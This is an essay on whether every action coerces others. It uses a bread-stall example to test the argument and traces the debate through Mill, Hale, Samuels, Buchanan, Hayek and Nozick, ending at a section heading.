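# Does every action coerce others? The argument from unavoidable influence

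## The argument and the terms it uses

Coercion, in its most familiar sense, is the use of force or threats to control what another person does. That is how Kiener, in *Coercion*, his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it, and the stock example is a robber who says "your money or your life". But people also limit one another's choices without force or threats. Whoever rents the only free flat on a street leaves the next applicant without it, and a shop that opens across the road cuts into what its neighbour can charge. One argument starts from effects like these and ends with the claim that everyone coerces everyone. In steps, it runs:

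1. Every act, and every failure to act, alters someone's options.
2. Altering someone's options limits that person's choice.
3. Limiting another person's choice by one's own conduct is coercion.
4. So everyone coerces others, all the time.

Some writers accept this conclusion, at least for economic life, which Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, treats under the heading of "a system of mutual coercion". A weaker argument keeps the first step and does without the word "coercion":

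1. Every act, and every failure to act, alters someone's options.
2. So nobody can avoid influencing what other people are able to do.
3. Nobody can fairly object to something that others cannot avoid doing.
4. So nobody can object to influence as such.

The strong argument amounts to an accusation against everyone, while people can use the weak one to defend themselves when someone complains about their influence. The strong argument also depends on two words with more than one meaning, "limits" and "coercion".

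### Options and what can happen to them

An option set is everything a person can do at a given moment, together with what they would have to give up for each action. For example, Ben has 10 coins and wants bread, and he is at a stall where a loaf costs 3 coins. His options for bread are to buy a loaf and keep 7 coins, or to go without and keep all 10.

To alter Ben's options is to change them in any way, whether by adding or removing a course of action or by making one more or less burdensome. To constrain his options is to remove a course of action or make one more burdensome, compared with some stated situation, which philosophers call the baseline. To coerce Ben, in the narrow sense, is to get him to do something, or not do it, by force or by a threat made for that purpose. In the broad sense, coercion is any limit that other people's conduct places on someone's choices, with no moral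 judgment implied. People also use the word broadly in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists its use for peer pressure, advertising, a person's upbringing and having to take part in a capitalist economy, before setting these uses aside in favour of the narrower sense.

Anna now arrives at the stall and might do any of five things. In the last case, a third customer, Carl, is standing behind Ben.

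| What Anna does | Whose options | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Buys the last loaf | Ben | Loaf and 7 coins, or no loaf and 10 | No loaf and 10 coins | Constrained: one course has gone |
| (b) Opens a second stall, so the price falls to 2 | Ben | Loaf and 7 coins, or no loaf and 10 | Loaf and 8 coins, or no loaf and 10 | Altered but not constrained |
| (c) Bids the price up to 5 | Ben | Loaf and 7 coins, or no loaf and 10 | Loaf and 5 coins, or no loaf and 10 | Constrained: one course costs more |
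| (d) Says she will buy every loaf unless Ben mends her fence | Ben | Loaf and 7 coins, or no loaf and 10, whether or not he mends the fence | The same two courses if he mends it; only no loaf and 10 coins if he refuses | Constrained, by a threat |
| (e) Leaves the last loaf, which Ben takes | Ben | Had Anna bought it: no loaf and 10 coins | Loaf and 7 coins, or no loaf and 10 | Altered in his favour |
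| (e) The same | Carl | Had Anna bought it: no loaf | No loaf, because Ben took it | None that Anna made |

### Does everything anyone does alter someone's options?

Step 1 has better support for acts than one might expect. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly slows or speeds other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different person then comes into existence, and everything that person later does is partly a result of the drive. They estimate that an act has probably changed a conception if it disturbs a total of 700,000 days of human life across everyone it affects. They concede that not every trip for milk reaches that number, so "almost every act" would be safer than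 "every act". Withdrawing from the world does not obviously avoid such effects, since someone who wants to seal himself into a bomb shelter must first buy it, travel there and stock it.

Their subject is harm rather than options, but the same causal reasoning applies to options, since a person who would not otherwise have existed may one day take the last loaf. I doubt this helps the strong argument much. Although such remote effects make step 1 nearly certain, they are also the effects people would be least inclined to call coercion.

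Failures to act are harder. In case (e) the loaf is on the stall both before and after Anna decides, so she has altered nothing between those two moments. Her holding back makes a difference only when compared with her buying the loaf, which would have sent Ben home without bread. On that comparison she has altered Ben's options for the better. She has not deprived Carl of the loaf, because he goes without it either way. If she buys it, he can't have it, and if she holds back, Ben buys it.

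A defender of step 1 can still apply it to Carl. Anna could have bought the loaf and given it to him, and compared with that, her holding back leaves him worse off. A similar comparison exists for practically any failure to act, because a person could nearly always have done something that left somebody with more. So step 1 holds for omissions if one may choose the comparison freely. But the same freedom would let one show that any conduct made somebody worse off, or better off. If the baseline is fixed in advance, many omissions take nothing from anyone.

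Step 1 also groups acts and omissions together, though much of moral philosophy separates them. The doctrine of doing and allowing, which MacAskill and Mogensen discuss at length, holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. The doctrine doesn't refute step 1, which concerns only what changes, not who is to blame. But it does give someone who accepts step 1 a reason to stop before step 3, since it would be odd to say that Anna coerces Carl by leaving a loaf on a stall, even if she could have given it to him.

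### Does altering options limit choice?

The second stall, case (b), is the clear counterexample to step 2 because Anna changes Ben's options without taking anything from him. He can now have a loaf and 8 coins, when before he could have a loaf and only 7.

One can reply that she has taken something from the first stallholder, who can no longer sell bread at 3 coins. That is true, so one act can widen one person's options and constrain another's. But the reply changes the claim, because step 2 was about the person whose options change, and Ben's options changed without shrinking. The strong argument would need a further premise, that widening one person's options always narrows someone else's, and the bread stall example doesn't establish that in general.

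A second difficulty is what "limits" means when a change removes some options and adds others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion uses laws against theft as an example. A threat of jail removes the option of stealing and staying out of prison. If the law also makes property secure, it adds options such as saving and trading. Whether people under such a law have more choice or less depends on how one adds these up, and there is no agreed way to do that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, theorists who try to measure overall freedom have to decide how to tell one option from another, whether to count them all equally, and how to weigh an impossible action against one that is merely difficult or expensive. Ben's case is easy to assess because only one price changed, but it would not be if Anna's new stall sold cheaper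 bread and also blocked the path to the well.

Theorists also differ over what counts as a constraint. Some count only physical impossibility, so buying the last loaf constrains Ben, but bidding up the price does not unless he can no longer pay. Others also count added difficulty and cost, as this report does.

### Does limiting choice amount to coercion?

The difference between constraining and coercing matters most at step 3. When Anna buys the last loaf, she removes an option Ben had, but she need not be trying to get him to do anything and may not know he exists. Bidding the price up to 5 is similar. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, describes a merchant who raises his prices and so leaves his customers worse off than before. He is making them a poorer offer, not threatening them.

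Anna's proposal about the fence is different because it is a threat. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. The two can have exactly the same form. The baker in effect tells Ben that he will get a loaf if he pays 3 coins and none if he doesn't. Anna tells him that she will leave him some bread if he mends her fence and buy it all if he doesn't. To distinguish threats from offers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which here is Ben's usual situation. If Ben doesn't pay the baker, he gets no loaf. He does not normally get free bread, so he is no worse off than usual and the baker has made an offer. If Ben doesn't mend the fence, he also gets no loaf. But he can normally buy bread whatever the state of Anna's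 fence, so he would be worse off than usual and her proposal is a threat.

Ben can still have bread or refuse to mend the fence, but Anna's threat stops him from doing both. It does so only if she really can buy up the stall and he has nowhere else to shop. Most theorists would say that she hasn't coerced him if he refuses and goes hungry, or if he mends the fence because he is sorry for her. They treat "coerce" as a success verb, meaning that the victim has to do what the threat demands, and do it to escape the harm. Kiener reports that a minority think of coercion as a technique that a person can use and fail with. The narrow sense defined above follows the majority, since it involves *getting* someone to do something.

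Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with, and the baseline can change. Suppose Anna has bought every loaf each morning for a month, for reasons that have nothing to do with Ben, and today she says she will leave him one if he mends the fence. This is an offer compared with what usually happens now, but a threat to withhold what he used to have if the baseline is the month before she started. Kiener distinguishes a statistical baseline, the course of events one would normally expect, from a moral baseline, the course of events that morality requires. On a moral baseline, the answer depends on whether Anna may buy all the bread, which facts about how much she usually buys cannot settle.

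Some philosophers build that moral question into the definition of coercion. On these moralised definitions, an act is coercive only if it violates a right or a duty. Some who hold moralised views also count a proposal as coercive if it improperly ties a permissible act to a demand, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime unless the culprit joins a clinical trial. On that view, Anna's fence proposal could be coercive even if she is entitled to spend her money on bread and buying it would not be coercive. Philosophers who reject moralised definitions point to a police officer who tells a gunman "drop the gun or I will shoot". They hold that she coerces him and is right to do so.

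Whether step 3 is true depends on the definition of "coerces". In the narrow sense it is false, since Anna can buy the last loaf without threatening anyone. In the moralised sense it is also false, unless every limit on another's choice violates a right or a duty. In the broad sense it is true by definition, but then the conclusion means only that everyone is always limiting somebody's choices. Anna's shopping and the robber's demand both count as coercion in this sense, which does not imply that they are alike in any other way. A reader who finds the conclusion alarming has probably accepted step 3 in the broad sense and then read "coerces" in the conclusion in the narrow sense.

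### The weaker argument

None of this refutes the weaker argument, which doesn't use the concept of coercion. That argument has some merit, because nobody could keep a rule against influencing others at all, and trying to keep it would have strange consequences. MacAskill and Mogensen reach a similar result for harm. They argue that if ordinary acts have countless unforeseeable victims, and the reasons against doing harm outweigh the reasons to benefit people, then one should try to do as little as possible. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, not as advice. The problem is worse for influence, because by step 1 doing nothing also alters what others can do.

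The implications of this depend on the words "as such". If Anna cannot avoid affecting whether Ben gets bread, he cannot fairly complain merely that she affected it, but he may still object to how she did it. She had to either buy the loaf or leave it, and both choices would have affected his options, but she did not have to bring up the fence. The premise that nobody can fairly object to what others cannot avoid rules out objecting to Anna's having some influence on Ben, but not to her choosing one influence over another when both were open to her.

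## Mill, Hale and Samuels: the claim that everyone coerces everyone, 1859–1975

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. In the fourth chapter he imagines a critic objecting that no one is entirely isolated, so nobody can act without affecting others. A man who ruins his health or wastes his money also hurts the people who depend on him, and he may lead others to copy him. If everything a person does affects someone, Mill's principle seems to protect no action from compulsion.

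Mill grants the facts but answers that society may step in only when such conduct breaks a definite obligation to identifiable people, as when a man drinks away the money he owes to his creditors or needs for his children. Society should tolerate the more diffuse effects for the sake of freedom. In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, he gives society jurisdiction over any conduct that damages other people's interests. This seems to cover nearly everything, but it only lets society consider whether interfering would do any good.

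In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that harm to other people's interests doesn't always justify interference. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's loss, wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thinks the losers have no right to be spared this, because people in general do better when everyone can pursue such aims without worrying about the disappointed. He thinks society should interfere only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. On this view, a successful candidate constrains the others by reducing their chances, but doesn't wrong them.

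Mill largely takes the contest for granted. He remarks that some conflicts of interest come from bad social institutions and are unavoidable only while those institutions last, but he does not ask here why so many people need the same few posts or who made the rules of the competition. Robert Lee Hale, an American lawyer and economist, asked these questions about property.

### Property, peanuts and work

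*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) is a review of *Principles of National Economy*, by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Richard Epstein, a defender of laissez-faire, writes in *The Assault that Failed* that people remember Carver's book today only for Hale's harsh criticism of it. Carver wanted a government that would prevent destruction and deception, enforce contracts, run lighthouses and regulate monopoly prices, but would not make people work or, with rare exceptions, direct industry. It would also stop private people from compelling one another. Hale set out to show that people under such a government would face a good deal of coercion from both the state and each other, although Carver's plan appeared to involve only a little from the state and none from private people.

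Hale begins with the state's protection of property, which Carver described as stopping non-owners from using force against owners. Hale objects that the law forbids much more than force. For example, it forbids quietly eating another person's peanuts, even though this involves no attack on anyone.

The owner can lift that prohibition whenever he likes, which gives him power over other people. He might let a customer eat a bag of peanuts for five cents. The customer does not want to give up the money, and pays only to avoid going without peanuts or accepting another seller's terms. Those alternatives also limit what the owner can charge, because he sells nothing if he asks for more than the customer would pay to avoid them.

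Hale then applies the same reasoning to a man who owns nothing and has to eat. No law forbids eating, but all the food belongs to somebody, the law forbids him to take it, and the owners are unlikely to give it away. He would need land to grow his own food, or machinery to make enough goods to live on, and both also have owners. So he needs money, and he can get it only by working for someone who has some. Hale concludes that the law of property coerces people into working for factory owners.

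No employer has to intend this compulsion. Each refuses to part with his own money, and his refusal matters more when another job is harder to find. The compulsion comes from many separate refusals backed by law, which makes Hale's case different from coercion in the narrow sense.

Customers can also put pressure on a business by withholding their money, and workers by withholding their labour. To show that this is coercion too, Hale compares wages with the upkeep of horses and slaves. An owner feeds his horses and slaves because they work badly when hungry. He is not giving in to anybody's will, so if anything coerces him, it is what Hale calls "the impersonal coercion by the facts of nature". An employer, by contrast, pays high wages because the workers want them and could leave if they didn't get them. To that extent he submits to their wills, and Hale asks what else "coercion" could mean.

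On Hale's account, people receive income in return for not using their power to harm others. Workers receive wages for not withholding their labour, and savers receive interest for investing money they could have spent. Landowners receive rent for not having the government keep everyone off their land, and entrepreneurs receive profits for taking risks they could decline. Hale therefore takes what Carver called a worker's "productivity" to measure the damage the worker could do by leaving.

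The peanut seller, like Ben's baker, is making an offer if the baseline is the customer's usual situation. Hale gets a different result because he compares the customer with someone whom no law keeps from taking the peanuts. His comparison is useful because it shows that the law partly creates the customer's usual situation, but it is an awkward baseline. If anyone could take peanuts without asking, fewer people would grow them, and there might be none for the customer to take.

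### Threats, promises and a neutral word

Carver denied that paying a price was like paying a tax. He argued that when the government taxes tobacco, it charges for permission to make or sell something it did not produce. Hale replied that an absentee factory owner also charges for something he did not produce. Even if the owner did perform a service, Hale added, that would bear on whether he deserved the money, but the customer would still be paying to escape a prohibition. Samuels (1984) published the two men's letters on the question in *On the Nature and Existence of Economic Coercion*.

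A more general reply to Hale is that coercion involves threats to do something unpleasant, while a seller or an employer only promises something pleasant in return. Hale tests this with a motorist who tells a pedestrian that, for a thousand dollars, he will take care to stop his car when they meet on the road, and that otherwise he will do nothing. The motorist proposes only to refrain from braking, yet most people would call this a threat. They would say the same of someone who demands extra money for doing what he has already contracted to do.

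Hale rejects the suggestion that these are threats because the motorist has a duty to brake and the contractor has a duty to perform, whether the duty is legal or moral. If coercion means demanding payment for not breaking a *legal* duty, then every legal system forbids all private coercion by definition, and nobody can sensibly ask whether a particular system allows any. If it means demanding payment for not breaking a *moral* duty, people will reason in a circle. They will condemn a form of economic pressure they vaguely dislike because it is "coercive", when they could call it coercive only because they had already judged it wrong.

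Hale is right that people who use a moralised definition of coercion can't cite the label as independent evidence that an act is wrong, but his objection does less damage to such definitions than he supposed. Someone could first establish on other grounds that the motorist owes the pedestrian ordinary care, and then use "coercion" for demands that exploit such a duty. This is no more circular than defining theft as taking what belongs to someone else, as long as one doesn't use the word "theft" to settle who owns the thing.

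Hale also considers drawing the line by purpose. Suppose a man is about to open a shop because he wants to run one, and an established shopkeeper pays him to stay away. Many people would deny that the newcomer extracted the money by a threat. They would think differently if he had planned to open the shop only so that his rival would pay him to stop. Hale suspects that this distinction is really a moral one, since people feel that a man who gives up something he wants ought to receive something for it.

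This is the weakest part of Hale's argument. Whether the man wanted a shop is a question about his motives, and we can often answer it without deciding whether he deserves to be paid. Motive also distinguishes Anna buying the last loaf because she is hungry from Anna threatening to buy every loaf unless Ben mends her fence. Hale asks whether anyone can draw a line between such cases, but some people having mixed motives doesn't show that there is no difference between the clear cases.

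Hale rejects all these distinctions and proposes to use "coercion" in a sense "which involves no moral judgment". He knows that this goes against ordinary usage, because people demand a special justification for anything labelled coercive and so are reluctant to apply the label to conduct they approve of, such as a worker's threat to quit. He argues that they would no longer take the word as a condemnation if they recognised that nearly all incomes come from private coercion.

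### Does moving control reduce coercion?

The neutral sense of coercion mattered to Hale because of how people argued about redistribution. Carver also wanted greater equality, and hoped to make unskilled labour scarcer through education and limits on immigration, and capital more plentiful through thrift. He called this programme "voluntaristic" and contrasted it with the coercive programmes of socialists and communists. In Hale's terms, Carver would change how effective each person's weapons were but mostly leave the weapons with the people who already held them. Carver could call only the socialist and communist programmes coercive because he had overlooked the coercion in the existing arrangements.

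Hale claims that when a law takes a factory from its owner and gives control to public officials, a guild or a union, it "merely" transfers to others the constraint that people exercise with the government's help, without increasing or reducing it. Somebody still decides who may use the factory and on what terms, and the law still keeps everyone else out. Hale extends the claim to whole economies, arguing that neither Carver's system nor communism is freer than the other, if "freer" means that people face less coercion from others.

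They may still differ in how much people can actually do. Carver himself had pointed out that traffic police give the average person more freedom of movement, even though they constrain drivers. Hale agrees, and says that whether other restrictions also increase freedom depends on the facts of each case.

The claim that constraint only changes hands is plausible for a single factory, at least if one counts legal prohibitions and the new controllers exclude as many people as the old owner did. It would not hold if the state turned a private wood into a common where anyone could walk. For whole economies, the claim is hard to reconcile with Hale's own view that an employer's threat to withhold wages is stronger when other jobs are harder to find. If one ministry took over every factory in the country, a worker who fell out with it would have no other factory employer to turn to. The pressure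 on him could therefore grow even though the law might keep him out of exactly as many buildings as before. Hale offers no measure of total coercion that would rule this out, and philosophers later debated more formally whether one person's gain in freedom has to be another's loss.

Hale argued that any set of laws affects who earns what and which goods people produce, so statesmen "cannot avoid interfering with economic matters". This is close to the premise of the weaker argument, that nobody can avoid influencing others. But Hale concluded that governments must study the effects of their laws and justify them, not that they might as well leave things alone. He thought the inequalities of his day were very far from matching people's needs or sacrifices, although he allowed that some might be worth keeping because they encouraged production.

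### Samuels and the desert island

Half a century later Warren Samuels, an economist at Michigan State University, built a general theory from Hale's publications and private papers. Its central distinction is between voluntary freedom, in which people decide what their alternatives will be as well as which to take, and volitional freedom, in which they only choose among alternatives that others have limited. A robber's victim who hands over his wallet acts volitionally, because he makes a choice, but not voluntarily, because he would have liked the option of walking away unmolested.

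Samuels defines coercion as the impact of other people's behaviour and choices that reduces someone's freedom from voluntary to volitional. Power is the capacity to have this impact, and whoever has power governs. A robber therefore governs his victim. A baker who withholds a loaf until he gets his price also governs his customer to some extent, and the customer governs the baker by withholding the money until he gets the loaf.

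The most extreme example is Robinson Crusoe. Alone on his island, Crusoe has voluntary freedom, apart from the habits he brought with him and the physical limits that Samuels sets aside. Once Friday arrives, each man limits the other's alternatives, and according to Samuels each coerces the other through "the mere presence and impact of his behavior and/or choices". Neither has to make a threat or a demand. On this account, Friday coerces Crusoe just by fishing from the best rock, because Crusoe must then fish somewhere else.

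This is the strong argument in nearly pure form, and it has the weakness shown by the example of the second bread stall. Friday may take the best rock, but he can also help Crusoe launch a canoe that was too heavy for one man. Samuels's definition counts only what Friday takes away, and its baseline is a state in which a person has nobody else to reckon with. Nobody living among others is in that state, so under this definition everyone is coerced, whatever anyone does.

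Samuels adds that, more realistically, coercion transforms "one bundle of volitional freedoms into another". This avoids the imaginary baseline, but taken literally it broadens the concept further, to cover every change in someone's options and not only those that constrain. Anna would have coerced Ben by opening her stall, although his options only improved.

Samuels wanted policy debates to ask who is in a position to coerce whom. If coercion is everywhere, it makes no sense to ask whether a society should have any. His example is funding for higher education. If governments and donors give the money to universities, students compete for places and the universities have more bargaining power. If the money goes to students as scholarships, the universities have to compete for them. Both arrangements involve coercion in his sense, but people can still have good reasons to prefer one. This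 point holds despite the objections to his definition, because it requires only that the two arrangements distribute bargaining power differently.

### Did Hale say this?

Some of the theory is plainly Hale's. Samuels quotes him as writing that "an act may be volitional without being voluntary", and calls the robber Hale's favourite illustration. In 1923 Hale wrote that some sort of coercive restriction is unavoidable. But Samuels offers the Crusoe case as a further example without referring to Hale, and it fits badly with the 1923 article.

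Nearly everyone who coerces in Hale's article does so by withholding something until a condition is met. The peanut seller, the employer, the worker and the motorist all want something, and the person under pressure can end it by giving them what they want. Friday wants nothing from Crusoe, so Crusoe has no demand to comply with. Hale considers wages coercive because the employer submits to the workers' wills, but he distinguishes them from the feeding of horses because nature has no will to submit to. When Crusoe moves to another rock, he is adjusting to what Friday does, much as he would adjust to the tide, and is not obeying any wish of Friday's about where he should fish.

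There is some evidence on the other side. The law of property keeps the hungry man away from other people's food before anyone has made him an offer, and Hale counts that as coercion. But that coercion comes from a state that will use force if necessary, whereas Friday is merely present. According to Samuels, Hale's private papers also discuss burdens that people impose on others without offering any way to avoid them, such as smoke, noise and congestion. In the passages that Samuels quotes, Hale calls these "burdens" and writes of restrictions that may be complete or conditional, but the description of the result as coercion is Samuels's own. Samuels also cites the papers for the view that the existence of a restriction matters more than anyone's intent.

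Hale probably moved some way towards the broader view, but his published argument remained mainly about bargaining. In *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* (1943), he still located the unnoticed coercion in the process of "freedom of contract". He can safely be credited with the claim that people coerce each other whenever they bargain over things they could withhold. Almost everyone in a market economy does this. Samuels extended the claim to people who merely get in each other's way.

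### The cedar trees and Buchanan's reply

While working on Hale, Samuels was also in dispute with James Buchanan, a leading figure in public choice theory, which applies economic analysis to the behaviour of voters and officials. The dispute began with a court case, which Petach (2021) describes in detail in *Whose State and Whose Economy?*. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives on red cedars without harming them and then attacks the leaves and fruit of apple trees. A Virginia statute of 1914 allowed the state to destroy certain cedars within two miles of an orchard without compensating their owners. Some of the owners sued, and in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Supreme Court ruled against them. The Court reasoned that doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would have been just as much a choice by the state.

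Samuels took up this reasoning in 1971. He argued that the government had to favour either the apple growers or the cedar owners, and that staying out would have favoured the cedar owners. Buchanan replied in 1972 that the state had decided too quickly, because the growers might have bargained with the cedar owners. If there were too many growers for that to work, an efficient solution would still have required everyone's agreement, and therefore fair compensation for the cedar owners. Petach notes that Buchanan also conceded that both groups might reasonably have accepted majority voting in advance, knowing that it would sometimes go against them.

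Buchanan's reply identifies a real gap in the argument from inaction. The state had to either act or do nothing, and the cedar owners would lose under the statute while the growers would lose without it. But if the growers had paid for the cedars, they could have saved their apples without leaving the cedar owners worse off. So even if somebody's options change whatever the state does, it does not follow that somebody has to bear an uncompensated loss.

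But "worse off than before" assumes that the cedar owners were entitled to keep trees that spread rust. If the apple growers had started with a right to grow apples free of rust, the cedar owners would have owed the payment. Samuels made this kind of objection in letters he and Buchanan exchanged in 1972 and 1973, published as *On Some Fundamental Issues in Political Economy* (Buchanan and Samuels, 1975). He argued that requiring everyone's consent to changes lets people who are already privileged keep what they have by refusing. He added that coercion exists "even in a market relying upon contracts", and that what matters is therefore the structure of power in which it occurs.

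In the letters, Buchanan objected to where such an analysis leads. Petach reports that in May 1972 he told Samuels that Samuels insisted too much on his own neutrality, and that an unbiased reader would find value judgments in his work, some of them strong. In March 1973 Buchanan wrote that he could not extrapolate Samuels's approach into "a viable future social order at all". In his own book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan starts from the existing legal order and asks how people could change it so that all or nearly all of them would gain.

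Samuels agreed that nobody can be completely free of values, but he insisted that he was describing how governments and markets work and that readers added the moral premises themselves. This answers the charge of bias better than it answers the worry about a viable order. Knowing that both the statute and its absence involve coercion does not help a legislator choose between them, and later critics similarly questioned the usefulness of so broad a concept. Buchanan's rule offers guidance, but only to someone who already accepts the existing distribution of rights as the starting point.

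## Hayek and Nozick: coercion as a deliberate use of another person, 1960–1998

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek, an economist and defender of free markets, had already defined coercion much more narrowly than Samuels later did. For Hayek, one person coerces another by controlling the other's circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, the other must serve the first person's ends instead of following a coherent plan of his own. He thought coercion was bad because it makes the victim "a bare tool" for someone else's purposes. By this definition, Friday would not coerce Crusoe by fishing from the best rock, since he isn't trying to make Crusoe serve his purposes.

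### Freedom with few options

Hayek distinguished whether a person is free from how many things that person can do. He thought a poor peasant who runs his own life could well be freer than a courtier who lives in luxury but must come whenever his prince calls. He also considered a penniless vagabond freer than a conscripted soldier, despite the soldier's security and comfort, and accepted that being free can include being free to starve.

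Hayek was arguing against writers such as John Dewey and John R. Commons, who equated liberty with the power to do things. He objected that if liberty is power, people will soon equate it with wealth, and anyone who wants to redistribute wealth can then claim to be defending liberty. Hale held that property law coerces a hungry man into factory work. On Hayek's definition, the man is poor, but nobody coerces him unless a particular person controls his circumstances closely enough to direct what he does. No factory owner has that much control if ten factories want workers.

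Hayek conceded that no society can do without coercion, because the only way to stop people from coercing one another is to threaten them with it. He wanted the state to have a monopoly on coercion and to use it through general rules that everyone knows in advance. People can plan around such rules, and most can avoid the penalties. Ronald Hamowy pointed out in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (1961) that a law could conscript every man for two years between the ages of 18 and 36 and still be general. Hayek had written that the predictability of conscription removes much of what is bad about coercion. In his reply to Hamowy he added that a country might need conscription to hold off worse coercion by a foreign enemy, which may justify conscription but doesn't show that conscripts are following their own plans.

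### The only spring in the desert

On its own, Hayek's definition would count much ordinary trade as coercion. The baker sets his terms so that Ben will pay 3 coins, which serves the baker's ends. Hayek therefore added that someone who sets conditions for a service does not coerce the customer unless the service is "crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value". By this test, a famous painter who will paint Hayek's portrait only for a very high fee does not coerce him.

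Hayek's example of a seller who does coerce is the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settled there assuming they could always buy water at a reasonable price. The other sources then dried up, and the settlers must do whatever the owner demands or die. According to a critique from the Mises Institute, this is a mistake, since Hayek allows the painter to refuse an exchange but calls it coercion when the spring's owner does the same. The case is hard for Hayek because the owner need not have done anything to the settlers. He did not dry up the other sources, and selling water at any price gives them an option they would not have if he kept it.

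Hamowy thought Hayek's exception had no clear limits. Hayek would say that a host who admits only guests in formal dress coerces nobody. But Hamowy imagined a guest who cares a great deal about his social standing and whose dinner jacket is at the cleaner's until after the party. By Hayek's wording, the host seems to threaten something this guest most values. Hamowy also asked what a reasonable price for the water would be. If Hayek meant the competitive price, nobody can work it out where there is no competition. The owner might begin to coerce at ten dollars a gallon or at a thousand, and it is unclear whether he coerces the settlers if he asks only for their friendship. Hamowy then imagined an owner who considers the spring sacred and will not sell at any price. This owner isn't trying to get the settlers to do anything, so he doesn't coerce them by Hayek's definition, although they would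 be better off if he sold them the water at a very high price.

The sacred spring is the least damaging of these cases, because a definition of coercion doesn't have to rank injuries. A murderer can harm his victim more than a robber does without coercing him into anything. The question about price is more serious. In his reply, *Freedom and Coercion*, Hayek added that the coercer must leave the other person in a position that person considers worse than if the coercer had not acted. Someone who only adds an option therefore does not normally coerce, "however high the price he makes me pay".

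By this test, the host of the party doesn't coerce anyone, because an invitation with a dress code is still an extra option. Neither does the owner of the spring, since water at a ruinous price is better than no water. Hayek still wanted to count the owner as a coercer, along with the only doctor available to perform an urgent operation. He explained that people regard such help as a right they can count on, so someone who offers it only on unusual terms makes their situation worse.

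Hayek had moved to a moral baseline. He now compared the settlers with people who receive the help they are entitled to, rather than with people to whom the owner sells nothing. This preserves his verdict on the spring, but the verdict now depends on the settlers having a right to help. Hamowy, who saw the sale of water as an ordinary contract, could reject the verdict by denying that right.

### Nozick's seven conditions

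The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to define coercion exactly in an essay called "Coercion" (1969), which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has influenced almost all later analytic work on the subject. He began from a proposal by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and repaired it case by case. The ethics handout *Coercion* lists the conditions he arrived at. Put in terms of a threatener and a recipient, the threatener coerces the recipient into not doing something if and only if:

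1. The threatener threatens to bring about some consequence if the recipient does it, and knows that he is making this threat.
2. The threatened consequence makes the action substantially less attractive to the recipient than it was before.
3. Part of the threatener's reason for deciding on that consequence is that it makes the action less attractive.
4. The recipient does not do it.
5. Part of the recipient's reason is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
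6. The recipient knows that the threatener has made the threat.
7. The recipient would be worse off for having done it and suffered the consequence.

Several of these conditions come from odd cases. A man shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot, but the hearer stops because he thinks the man has seen a loose rock above him. Condition 6 excludes this case because the hearer is only being cautious. Condition 3 is more complicated than a requirement that the threatener want the recipient to comply, because that requirement would exclude some cases of coercion. A robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse to pay hopes for a refusal, but he fully intends to shoot if he gets one, and a victim who hands over the money has still acted under coercion. Condition 7 deals with a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if his companion speaks another word.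 He gives her a reason to stop, since he would no longer hear her, but she would suffer nothing by going on.

The conditions describe stopping someone from acting, but they also cover making someone act. In the fence example, the action Anna wants to stop is Ben's refusal.

| What Anna does | Result under Nozick's conditions |
|---|---|
| (a) Buys the last loaf | Fails condition 1, because she threatens nothing |
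| (b) Opens a second stall | Fails condition 1, and makes buying bread more attractive |
| (c) Bids the price up to 5 | Fails condition 1. Bread costs Ben more, but the rise doesn't depend on anything he does |
| (d) Says she will buy every loaf unless Ben mends her fence | Meets all seven, if Ben believes her and mends the fence to keep his bread |
| (e) Leaves the last loaf | Fails condition 1 for both Ben and Carl |

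A small change to the fence case shows that the speaker's reasons can determine whether a statement is a threat or a warning. Suppose Anna's goats get through the gap in the fence and eat her vegetables. She tells Ben, truthfully, that if the gap stays open she will have to live on bread and will buy every loaf. Ben has the same options as before, and may mend the fence for the same reason. But Anna would buy the bread because she was hungry, not to make refusing worse for Ben, so condition 3 fails and she has only given him a warning.

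Hale used his example of two would-be shopkeepers to doubt that anyone could distinguish between their motives without a moral judgment. Condition 3 draws roughly that distinction, but it doesn't settle every case. The handout describes an employer who would honestly prefer to close if the workers voted for a union, and who tells them so to discourage them from doing it. Nozick's condition concerns the reason for the closure, and this employer wouldn't be closing to punish the workers, which suggests that his announcement is a warning rather than a threat. Critics may reply that the workers feel the same pressure either way, and that the employer meant them to feel it.

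Applying the seven conditions also requires recognising a threat. Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, which could be either statistical (what usually happens) or moral (what morality requires). He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs an unpleasant task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one. A second case gives the opposite result. A drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. This is a threat compared with their usual dealings, but if he ought not to be selling drugs at all, he withholds nothing that morality requires him to supply.

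Nozick wanted to call both proposals threats. He suggested that where the two baselines differ, the recipient's preference decides between them. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, and the addict prefers the usual one. Michael Gorr later asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed letting them decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would prefer all sorts of things, such as wages for no work. By that standard, an employer who says he will dismiss idle workers is making a coercive threat. Nozick avoids this problem by allowing only two baselines, though one of them already includes a judgment about right and wrong.

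### Twenty-six couples

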